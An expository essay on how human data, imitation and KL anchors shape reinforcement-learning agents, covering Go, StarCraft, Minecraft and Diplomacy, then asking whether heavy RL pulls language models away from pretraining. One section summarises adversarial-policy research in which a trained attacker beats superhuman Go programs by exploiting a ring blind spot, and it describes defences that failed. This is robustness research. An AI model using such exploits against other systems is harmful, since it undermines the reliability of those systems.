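Go provides a much larger test of whether people can learn from these programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. The study used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the move KataGo would have played. The quality of human play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs the following year.

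Players also began new sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game. Before 2016, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. After the programs arrived, the new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

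Memorising the programs' moves can't easily explain the professionals' improvement on its own. About 40% of the human moves in the data matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations also improved, as did moves after the 20th, by which point 99% of games had reached a sequence never seen before. KataGo rated the moves, so some of the improvement could reflect a shift towards the moves it favours. But KataGo is so much stronger than any human that its ratings are mostly a good guide to winning.

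Other evidence indicates that access to the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean army, who could not use the programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. It also describes a study in which the quality of play rose by about two percentage points in less than two years after a free program appeared in 2017. Younger players gained the most.

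Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024 and found that openings remained recognizable after AlphaGo. This suggests that the programs' ideas were not very foreign. The mix of first and second moves changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Beheim also mapped games by the similarity of their first 50 moves and found that some existing groups of openings expanded slightly after 2016, but no new group formed. Openings changed much more in the early 1930s, when Japanese professionals experimented with radically new ones.

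Beheim's result is compatible with that of Shin and colleagues. Players seem to have kept their familiar ways of starting a game while finding better and less familiar moves within them.

The best evidence of convergence comes from replaying old games. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites work in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero went through human games from the last 300 years. Its moves matched the humans' more often in more recent games, and agreement rose steeply after 2017. The steep rise probably reflects people learning from the programs, but the slower rise before it can't, because there was nothing to copy. For centuries, people had been moving towards the choices that a program would later reach from random play, most likely because both were learning which moves win at Go.

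### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

These studies compare people and programs mostly in positions that arise in normal play. In some unusual positions, the programs fail badly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program only to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well by ordinary standards. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it.

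The attack also worked, though less often, against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never trained against. Human experts could learn it from the games and then consistently beat the programs without a computer's help.

Unlike move 37, this behaviour is alien because the program misses something that is easy to put into words: the opponent has surrounded the ring and is about to capture it. People can check whether a group is in danger by counting the empty points next to it, and this works for a ring just as it does for any other shape. KataGo's network had to learn to judge danger from the shapes in its training games, and that judgement may not extend to a shape it has rarely seen. This supports Turner's caution that AlphaZero's values might not track winning in positions very different from those in its training.

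Training on human games might not have prevented the problem. Large surrounded rings are rare in human play too, so a network trained to imitate people would have had few examples to learn from.

More training of the same kind has not removed the flaw. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training KataGo on ring positions that people had constructed, training it in repeated rounds against new attackers, and replacing its convolutional network with a different type. Some defences stopped the known attack, but new attackers trained against each defence still beat it, and most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The flaw survived the change of network, so the small pattern detectors of convolutional networks can't be its only cause.

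## What a human start changes

Training on human games might not have fixed KataGo's blind spot, but starting RL from a network that imitates people can still determine whether training makes progress at all and which of several equally good ways of playing a system learns. People also argue that starting this way limits how strong a system can become, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### Finding the first reward

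Even random games of Go have a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from straight away.

Now suppose the task is to answer a question, and the only correct answer is ten tokens long. A token is a word or piece of a word, and a language model might choose each one from a vocabulary of 50,000. A network with random weights chooses more or less at random, so its chance of giving the answer is

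$$\frac{1}{50{,}000^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{10^{47}}$$

At a billion attempts a second, the first success would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years. Until then every attempt earns zero, so the multiply-by-$z$ rule makes every adjustment zero. An answer with nine correct tokens changes the network no more than one with none. Real questions allow more than one wording, but even a billion billion acceptable wordings would leave the odds at one in $10^{29}$.

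If pretraining on human text raises the probability of the right token to one half at each of ten steps, the chance of a correct answer is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. A few thousand attempts then produce some correct answers for RL to reinforce.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, show the same effect on a five-by-five grid. An agent earned a reward of 1 for visiting the bottom right corner and then the top left, and 0 otherwise. Agents that started from random weights never learned the task. Others first learned to imitate a player that moved between the two corners and output "A" before heading to one and "B" before heading to the other. These agents did learn the task, and they learned much faster if they could produce the letters themselves. Training on the reward led one agent to combine the two skills it had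 imitated. It output "A", walked to the bottom right, output "B" and walked to the top left.

The player they imitated was a script, so the first policy doesn't need to be human to get training started, as long as it sometimes reaches the reward.

### StarCraft with and without human games

In StarCraft II, a video game, two players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. A player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a DeepMind agent that was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

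StarCraft, like Go, can have a winner, but its new strategies are harder to discover. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. When it first builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training on reward steers it away from aircraft long before it has learned to use them well. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to show how useful aircraft are.

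AlphaStar's developers dealt with this by using human data throughout. The network first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During RL, an anchor penalised it for moving away from a fixed copy of the imitation network. In some games, the agent also earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player put up buildings. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much each contributed in a smaller experiment with one map, one pairing of armies and limited training.

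| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no RL | 936 |
| Human start, then RL | 1,020 |
| Human start, then RL with an anchor | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts rates 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent rates 418. The agent without human data was therefore barely playing. It might have improved with longer training, so its rating doesn't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn from scratch.

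The third and fourth rows are more surprising. RL added only 84 points to the imitation network when human data was used only for the start, and the anchor added another 380. A 380-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. Human data evidently helped most when it influenced the network throughout RL.

Starting from human data also affected how the finished agent played. AlphaStar's controls let it do a few things people can't easily do, such as selecting any set of units wherever they are on the map. Vinyals and colleagues report that it didn't seem to exploit these abilities, and they attribute this to the human data.

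### Minecraft with and without human video

To get a log in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things from them, a player has to hit a tree for three seconds. An agent that acts 20 times a second must choose "attack" 60 times in a row. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance that a random policy does this at $1/2^{60}$, or about one in $10^{18}$, even when the policy starts in front of a tree.

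They turned to online videos of people playing and collected about 70,000 usable hours. A video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, so they also paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it. That network then labelled the online videos with actions, and a second network learned from them to imitate the players.

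The researchers used RL to train an agent to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that takes proficient players more than 20 minutes in most attempts. The agent earned reward for each item along the way. Starting from random weights, it earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from the imitation network, it learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but not to smelt the ore.

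The best agent started from an imitation network given extra training on videos of the early game. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, compared with 57% for people with the same goal and time limit. It found diamonds in almost 20% of games, compared with 15% for people, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 12%.

All these human-start agents had an anchor. When Baker and colleagues removed it from the best one, progress stopped after 100,000 games, less than a tenth of the full run, with the agent still making only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The imitation network likely had some ability to carry out later steps, such as making a wooden pickaxe, but lost it while reward was improving its tree-chopping, because the later steps brought no reward until the agent had mastered the earlier ones. An anchor protects all the imitation network's skills, including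 those that haven't yet been rewarded.

Baker and colleagues called such tasks impossible to learn from scratch with RL. Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data or a series of easier tasks. Like MuZero, DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts the results of its actions. It trains its policy on 16-step sequences imagined with the model, instead of using the model for tree search. A value network estimates the rewards that would come after those 16 steps.

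The DreamerV3 and VPT experiments differed in their tasks as well as their algorithms. Collecting a diamond is an earlier step than making a diamond pickaxe, and Baker and colleagues had chosen especially difficult controls for VPT, in which the agent drags items around menus with a mouse. Much of the earlier research on Minecraft had used ready-made commands for crafting and attacking. Still, DreamerV3 shows that "impossible from scratch" was too strong as a general claim about finding diamonds. Human recordings remain useful in this research, and agents in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), which introduced Dreamer 4, learn by imitating them.

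A human start is therefore one of several ways to reach the first reward. The Generals.io agent reached it by starting with bases a few steps apart, and OpenAI Five reached it by earning reward for small achievements. Reaching it is much harder when the task is to produce a ten-token answer, because there are no small achievements to reward unless somebody defines them.

### Does the start limit final strength?

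An advantage at the start can disappear completely by the end of training. In another of Hanna and Corrado's examples, an agent stands in a row of ten squares with a goal at the right-hand end. Its starting policy contains two rules, one that always walks left and one that always walks right, and it begins by following the bad one. After one round of improvement, it has learned to switch to the good rule. After ten rounds, it walks right under either rule and no longer switches. The good rule lets the agent improve quickly, but the final policy is the best one for the task, which this method would have found from any start.

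Something similar holds for Go and chess, at least in theory. These are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Write $u(\pi, \sigma)$ for the first player's expected result when the first player uses policy $\pi$ and the second uses $\sigma$. The two policies are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing policy alone. Now suppose two training runs, one with a human start and one without, reach different equilibria, $(\pi_1, \sigma_1)$ and $(\pi_2, \sigma_2)$. Then

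$$u(\pi_1, \sigma_1) \le u(\pi_1, \sigma_2) \le u(\pi_2, \sigma_2)$$

The first inequality holds because $\sigma_1$ is the second player's best reply to $\pi_1$, so no other reply can give the first player a worse result. The second holds because $\pi_2$ is the first player's best reply to $\sigma_2$. Swapping the two runs gives the same inequalities in reverse, so all these results must be equal. A player from one run can therefore face a player from the other without getting a worse result.

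Each of these policies is a minimax policy: it gets the best result that a player can guarantee against any opponent. Self-play pushes towards such policies because training rewards each side for exploiting the other's weaknesses. The simplest self-play can cycle, as when a player of rock, paper, scissors keeps switching to whatever beats the last move. Some algorithms avoid this, for example by averaging over all the policies so far. AlphaStar trained against frozen copies of its earlier versions for the same reason.

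If training reached minimax play, a human start would make no difference to the final result. Real training stops well short of that, as the ring attack on KataGo shows, so a human start might still give a program some bad habits or prevent others.

The usual evidence that a human start teaches bad habits is the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, which had a human start. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games to 11. Each program had two hours of thinking time per game and ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips. In a separate tournament, AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 Elo points higher, which predicts winning 87% of games, close to the 89% it won.

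AlphaGo Zero was clearly the stronger program, but the human start may not be the reason. Master also had the handcrafted board features and fast playouts that Silver and colleagues left out of AlphaGo Zero, and either could have weakened it. The two programs may not have had the same amount of training, and the match compared only one finished program of each kind. A clean test would train the same program several times from each start and change nothing else. The imitation network in the same paper can't substitute for that test, because it was trained without RL.

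The match shows that a program trained without human games can beat a very strong one that began with them. Because Master was superhuman, the match doesn't show that a human start keeps a program near human level.

### When several conventions work equally well

Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each swerves left or right. If both swerve to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they crash and each scores 0. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both equilibria, and self-play will settle on one of them largely by chance. Two agents from runs that settled differently will crash every time they meet, even though each drove perfectly with its own partner.

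The argument for zero-sum games fails here at its first inequality. When $\sigma_1$ is the other driver's best reply to $\pi_1$, it also gives the first driver the highest possible reward, so $u(\pi_1, \sigma_1)$ is 1 and $u(\pi_1, \sigma_2)$ is 0. More training doesn't help, because both conventions already earn the highest possible reward. The system can learn which convention people use from a record of how they drive, but not from the reward.

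Language is the most extensive convention of this kind. If agents trained from scratch could send each other messages in a game that rewards cooperation, they might develop an efficient code. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this code would almost certainly not be English.

### Diplomacy from scratch

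Diplomacy is a board game in which seven European powers compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write down their orders and reveal them together. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order matches the move that player makes. In the no-press version, which these studies use, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate by guessing what the others expect. The seven scores always add up to 100%, but two players can still gain together at the expense of the other five, so the minimax argument doesn't apply.

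In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play from random weights. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders, so one network proposes a few dozen. The program looks one turn ahead, computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and trains the network to propose the moves in that equilibrium. It also tries small changes to good moves to find moves that the network would not propose. This worked much better than trying random orders.

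The method was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Five human players, all ranked in the top 30 and including the number one, played 26 games against DORA. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after an adjustment to remove some of the luck. As in Go, reward alone had produced superhuman play but left a similar weakness, and an opponent trained only to beat this agent won 90.5% of the time.

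The result was very different with seven players. The table shows how one agent scored when it played against six copies of another. If all seven players did equally well, each would score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that imitates human players and looks one turn ahead, and the human-start agent is described below.

| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
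| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot almost never scored among DORAs, so DORA's poor score among SearchBots was probably not due simply to weakness. The two runs of DORA are even better evidence, because each did badly among copies of the other even though they used the same method with different random seeds. Each run had apparently developed its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack.

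The incompatibility was only partial, because much of DORA's tactical skill was useful no matter who else was playing. It scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, an older and weaker imitator of human players.

### A human start without an anchor

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) began the human-start agent's self-play with networks that had learned from human games. The agent was much stronger than SearchBot, but to get this result the researchers had to take its candidate moves from the original imitation network throughout self-play and stop training early.

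Further training made it play worse with human-like players. Its score among SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. A version that updated its own proposals during self-play scored lower still, at 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000, though the difference between those two scores is within the margin of error.

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) then measured the drift directly by checking, at many points in training, how often an agent's most probable order matched the one a person had given in about 630 games that the imitation network had not seen. The agent with a human start and no anchor moved away from human play as training went on, and so did DORA.

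Starting from human play left an agent's later play closer to that of humans, but it was not enough to keep the agent near human conventions. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that the human-start agent with fixed proposals predicted 37.8% of human orders, compared with 29.1% for DORA.

The reward did not necessarily favour the new conventions. In self-play, every player is a copy of the same agent, so when one drifts, its partners drift too, and none of them penalises the change. Drivers who learned only from each other could switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in the same way, and only someone who joined them later would notice.

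### How an anchor works

An anchor makes such drift costly. Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that a fixed imitation of people gives to move $a$, and $r(a)$ the expected reward for that move. An anchored agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to moves that people rarely make. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

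At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve the total. This requires $r(a) - \lambda \log(\pi(a)/\tau(a))$ to be the same for every move, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{r(a)/\lambda}$$

The agent starts with the human probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose that people play a certain move once in 10,000 times, and that its expected reward is 0.5 higher than that of every alternative. Its probability under the anchored policy is

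$$\frac{0.0001\, e^{0.5/\lambda}}{0.0001\, e^{0.5/\lambda} + 0.9999}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the exponential is about 148 and the agent plays the move 1.5% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the exponential is about 22,000 and the probability rises to 69%. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the probability is so close to 100% that the human preference no longer matters. The agent plays the move half the time when $\lambda$ is about 0.054, so halving $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.05 takes it from nearly always following people to usually ignoring them.

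The anchor has a very different effect on moves that people practically never make. When rewards lie between -1 and +1, one move can be better than another by at most 2, so at $\lambda = 0.05$ reward can multiply the odds of one move over another by at most $e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$. A move with a human probability of $10^{-20}$ would stay below 1% even if it turned a certain loss into a certain win. If its human probability is exactly zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the reward.

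When two conventions differ only in how often people use them, $r$ is equal for both and the formula leaves their human proportions unchanged. An anchor therefore solves the drivers' problem by keeping to what people do when reward favors neither convention. It still lets reward correct human mistakes that reduce $r$ enough.

The imitation network has to stay fixed for this to work. Suppose each round of training uses $\lambda = 0.1$ but measures the penalty from the previous round's policy. If the rewards don't change, the policy after $n$ rounds is proportional to $\tau(a)\, e^{n r(a)/\lambda}$, the same as with a fixed anchor and a penalty coefficient of $0.1/n$. The rare move reaches 1.5% after one round, 69% after two and almost 100% after ten, by which point the human start has almost no influence. Anchors in language-model training follow the same formula, so whether the reference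 stays fixed matters there too.

### Stronger and still human

Jacob and colleagues found that an anchored agent can become stronger without becoming less like people. They took networks that imitate chess and Go players and added a short tree search, which keeps the result close to the network's priors, much as an anchor does. In chess, search raised the share of moves the networks predicted correctly for players rated between 1900 and 1999 from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, the share for professionals rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The networks with search also won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it.

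A little search probably brought the programs closer to human play because good players look ahead, which a network that only imitates their moves doesn't fully capture. When the researchers let search override the priors more freely, the programs predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation network in both games.

In Diplomacy, an anchored search with $\lambda = 0.1$ predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it was slightly stronger than a search with no anchor and predicted human orders better. Playing somewhat like a human is an advantage in a game where success depends on fitting in with others.

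### Diplodocus

That method added an anchor only when the program played. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) also used the anchor during self-play, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Its training was much like DORA's, but each time the program computed an equilibrium, it penalised the players for departing from a fixed model that imitated people.

The penalty varied between players and between training and play. In the version called Diplodocus-High, each player in the calculation had a $\lambda$ of either 0.01 or 0.1, chosen at random, so the agent learned to play against a mixture of more and less conventional players. When Diplodocus chose its own orders in a real game, it used a $\lambda$ of only 0.0001 after the first turn. With a penalty that small, a move that people make once in 10,000 times becomes the agent's most likely choice if it improves the expected score by a tenth of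 a percentage point. The penalty therefore barely constrained the agent's own choices. The agent stayed compatible with people mainly through its predictions of how everyone else would play and the values it had learned by playing with those simulated players.

The researchers tested it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one program, and nobody knew which player was the program. Four programs played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had learned to score as high as possible against opponents who play exactly like the imitation network.

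| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The ranking uses Elo ratings and covers players who played at least five games. Two people had higher average scores than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other played one.

The margins of error for the top three programs are about four percentage points, so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 too early. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger than these uncertainties, and it confirms with real people what the games against SearchBot had suggested.

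Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all chose a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

DORA differs from Diplodocus-High in more than the anchor, since DORA also had no human data in its starting networks or search. The evidence that the anchor matters comes from comparing Diplodocus-High with the agent that had a human start but no anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues tracked both agents through training, using the same search settings for play. Diplodocus-High became much stronger against human-like opponents and continued to predict human moves well, while the other agent did far worse on both measures.

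### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a few short hints, such as which of a player's cards are red. By convention, a hint can also carry a second message, such as "play this card now". Systems trained by self-play can develop very efficient conventions, but a human partner won't know them.

Earlier studies cited by Bakhtin and colleagues found that agents trained by ordinary self-play do badly with human partners in Hanabi, even though the game has no opponents and no open conversation. Jacob and colleagues added an anchored search to a network that imitates human players. The combination predicted human moves at least as well as the network alone and scored far more points.

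Some researchers have tried to train agents to cooperate with people without human data, for example by discouraging conventions that a stranger could not work out. According to Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), these methods had some success in simplified settings, but nobody had yet shown that they could compete with people in a large cooperative game.

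## Whether heavy RL moves language models away from human data

Diplodocus stayed compatible with people because its developers anchored its training to a fixed model that imitated human play. Developers of language models use far more RL than they did a few years ago, and some have weakened or removed the similar anchor in their own training. If this continues, pretraining on human text might come to matter as little to the finished model as the random starting weights did to AlphaGo Zero.

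### What independence from the start would look like

To test whether pretraining still affects a behaviour after RL, researchers could give the same RL to two models pretrained on different text, then repeat one of the runs from the same pretrained model with a new random seed. Pretraining has stopped mattering for that behaviour if the models with different pretraining differ in it no more than the two trained from the same pretrained model. The repeat is necessary because chance alone can make two runs differ, as it did when two runs of DORA developed incompatible conventions.

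RL may move some behaviours further from human data than others. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests. After enough RL, models from both starts might pass nearly all of them, so the pass rate would not show which start a model had. But variable names, comments and the model's tone with its user don't affect this reward, and where two options earn the same reward, the anchor formula preserves their proportions from human data. These habits may still drift because they share weights with the rewarded ones, but the reward does not push them in any particular direction. A model could therefore program much like one trained from nothing and still talk like its pretraining text.

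Pretraining a leading model twice for such a test would be very expensive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using small chess models trained in the same stages as a language model. Networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters first learned to predict the moves in human games from the online chess server Lichess. They then learned to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, RL trained them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise. The researchers varied the amounts of both pretraining and RL to see whether more RL erased the differences left by pretraining.

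It did not. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, so lower is better. If RL erased the start, the loss should have become a worse guide to puzzle scores as RL went on. Instead, the rank correlation between them strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99, ignoring its sign, as RL grew from $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. Shen and colleagues summarise the pattern as

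$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

where $R$ is the puzzle score, $L$ the pretraining loss, $C$ the computation spent on RL and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed reference amount. The function $g$ gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, and it rises with the number of parameters $N$ and, more strongly, with the number of pretraining tokens $T$. If one model gains five percentage points from each tenfold increase and a better-pretrained one gains eight, RL widens the gap between them.

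The formula can't hold forever, since no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. On easy puzzles, the stronger models were already approaching that limit. For the 20-million-parameter models, the runs were long enough to estimate where scores would level off, and pretraining loss predicted that level too.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text and applied RL to 14 versions of it, trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has seen something similar in a much larger model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that reducing pretraining loss improved performance after RL.

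Over the range these experiments tested, heavier RL made the quality of the starting model matter more. The experiments varied how much human data the models had seen, and measured playing strength. They don't show whether a model trained on different players would end up with a different style, or whether the results would hold with RL on the scale of AlphaZero's.

### RL's share of the computation

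Early reasoning models, which learn through RL to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, used much less computing time for RL than for pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reports that RL for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 101,000 processor hours, while pretraining the underlying model took about 2.66 million, or 26 times as many. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also describes RL as a small fraction of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

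Cursor has gone much further with its model Composer 1.5. According to the marketing agency Digital Applied, post-training (all the training after pretraining) used more computation than the pretraining of the base model. Post-training can include methods other than RL, so RL alone may not account for more than half of the total computation.

In the chess experiments, the best split of the training budget between pretraining and RL also shifted towards RL as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter model, RL's share of the best split rose from 5% to 32%. With a small budget, it was better to keep pretraining, because RL achieved little when it started from a weak model.

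RL's share of computation is an awkward measure of its influence, because RL, like AlphaZero's self-play, uses so much computation to produce attempts. Comparing models that share a pretrained network avoids this problem. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model as GPT-4o. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, placed several OpenAI models on an index of general capability. The figures below come from Faisal's account in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

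| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits RL with much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 on an index of task success. GPT-4.5 had a better pretrained network than o3 but scored 12 points lower. RL can evidently improve a model's ability more than substantially better pretraining can. But the index doesn't show whether a model succeeds by human methods or by strange ones.

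Pretraining is also improving as RL grows. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Leading models are therefore getting more RL on top of a much better imitation of their training data.

There is also some evidence that more RL keeps improving models, which gives developers a reason to keep adding it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes an RL method with sustained, log-linear improvement, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation yields roughly the same gain.

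### How much an episode can teach

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the best-known case that RL teaches a language model very little for the compute it uses. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compares how many bits of information a model can learn from pretraining and from RL. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. By late pretraining, the model already predicts text well, so each token gives it perhaps 3 bits of new information. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most 1 bit from each answer, and only after writing the whole answer.

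Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable answer length for training early reasoning models, and guesses a million for tasks that would take a person an hour or more. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens offers a model $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If the model then writes another 10 trillion tokens in RL, in answers of 10,000 tokens each, it receives a billion rewards, which offer at most $10^9$ bits, or one thirty-thousandth as many.

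Even 1 bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the reward carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.29 when it succeeds 95% of the time and 0.08 when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Training therefore teaches most when tasks are neither easy nor hopeless, and developers have to keep replacing them as the model improves.

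Ord warns that the calculation gives only a ceiling on what a model could learn, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that developers can award partial credit instead of marking answers only right or wrong, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an answer was right matters for every task of that kind, whereas much of pretraining goes into predicting the exact wording of text such as hasty comments on a discussion board.

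AlphaGo Zero is another reason for caution, since it became superhuman on about 5 million bits, compared with the billion in the example. But it had only one game to learn, and it used tree search, which RL on language models normally lacks.

Ord uses this last difference to explain how RL can be so inefficient yet so successful. In his view, RL takes a system very far in a narrow area, and pretraining gives it breadth. DeepMind's Atari programs became excellent at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Improved pretraining made language models better at thousands of things their developers had never thought about. Ord expects RL to improve models mainly in the subjects that developers choose to train on.

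If Ord is right, heavy RL could make a language model close to a blank-slate system in programming or mathematics while leaving most of its other behaviour as pretraining shaped it. But his hypothesis is about ability, and changes in general habits, such as how a model responds to obstacles, might spread to other domains more easily than skills do.

Epoch AI's reply addresses a related estimate that Ord read off a chart OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much thinking per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in thinking. Epoch AI objects that the chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that RL methods have probably improved a great deal since. In one smaller comparison, a newer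 method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as the standard one. RL also let models do some long tasks that they could not do before with any amount of thinking time.

Some developers get more than one bit of information from an attempt. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method for attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the job, the final reward barely reflects the mistake. So the developers go back to that point, insert a hint that lists the available tools, and record how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. They then train the model to produce the improved probabilities without the hint.

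That is much more like AlphaGo Zero's training target than a single reward is, because it corrects many probabilities at one point in the attempt. But the correction comes from the model's own understanding of a hint in English, so the hint would do nothing without pretraining.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use an even denser reward. Their model writes a short thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document, and the reward is

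$$r = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really comes next, $x_{<t}$ the text before it and $c_t$ the thought. The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without a thought. A thought earns reward to the extent that it makes the real text more probable. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, this raised the average score on a set of mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, whereas further ordinary pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9.

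This is RL in the full sense, and all of its reward comes from predicting existing documents better. A laboratory could use 90% of its computation on it without moving the model away from human data, so RL's share of computation isn't enough to determine whether a model has moved away.

### What "Zero" means in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

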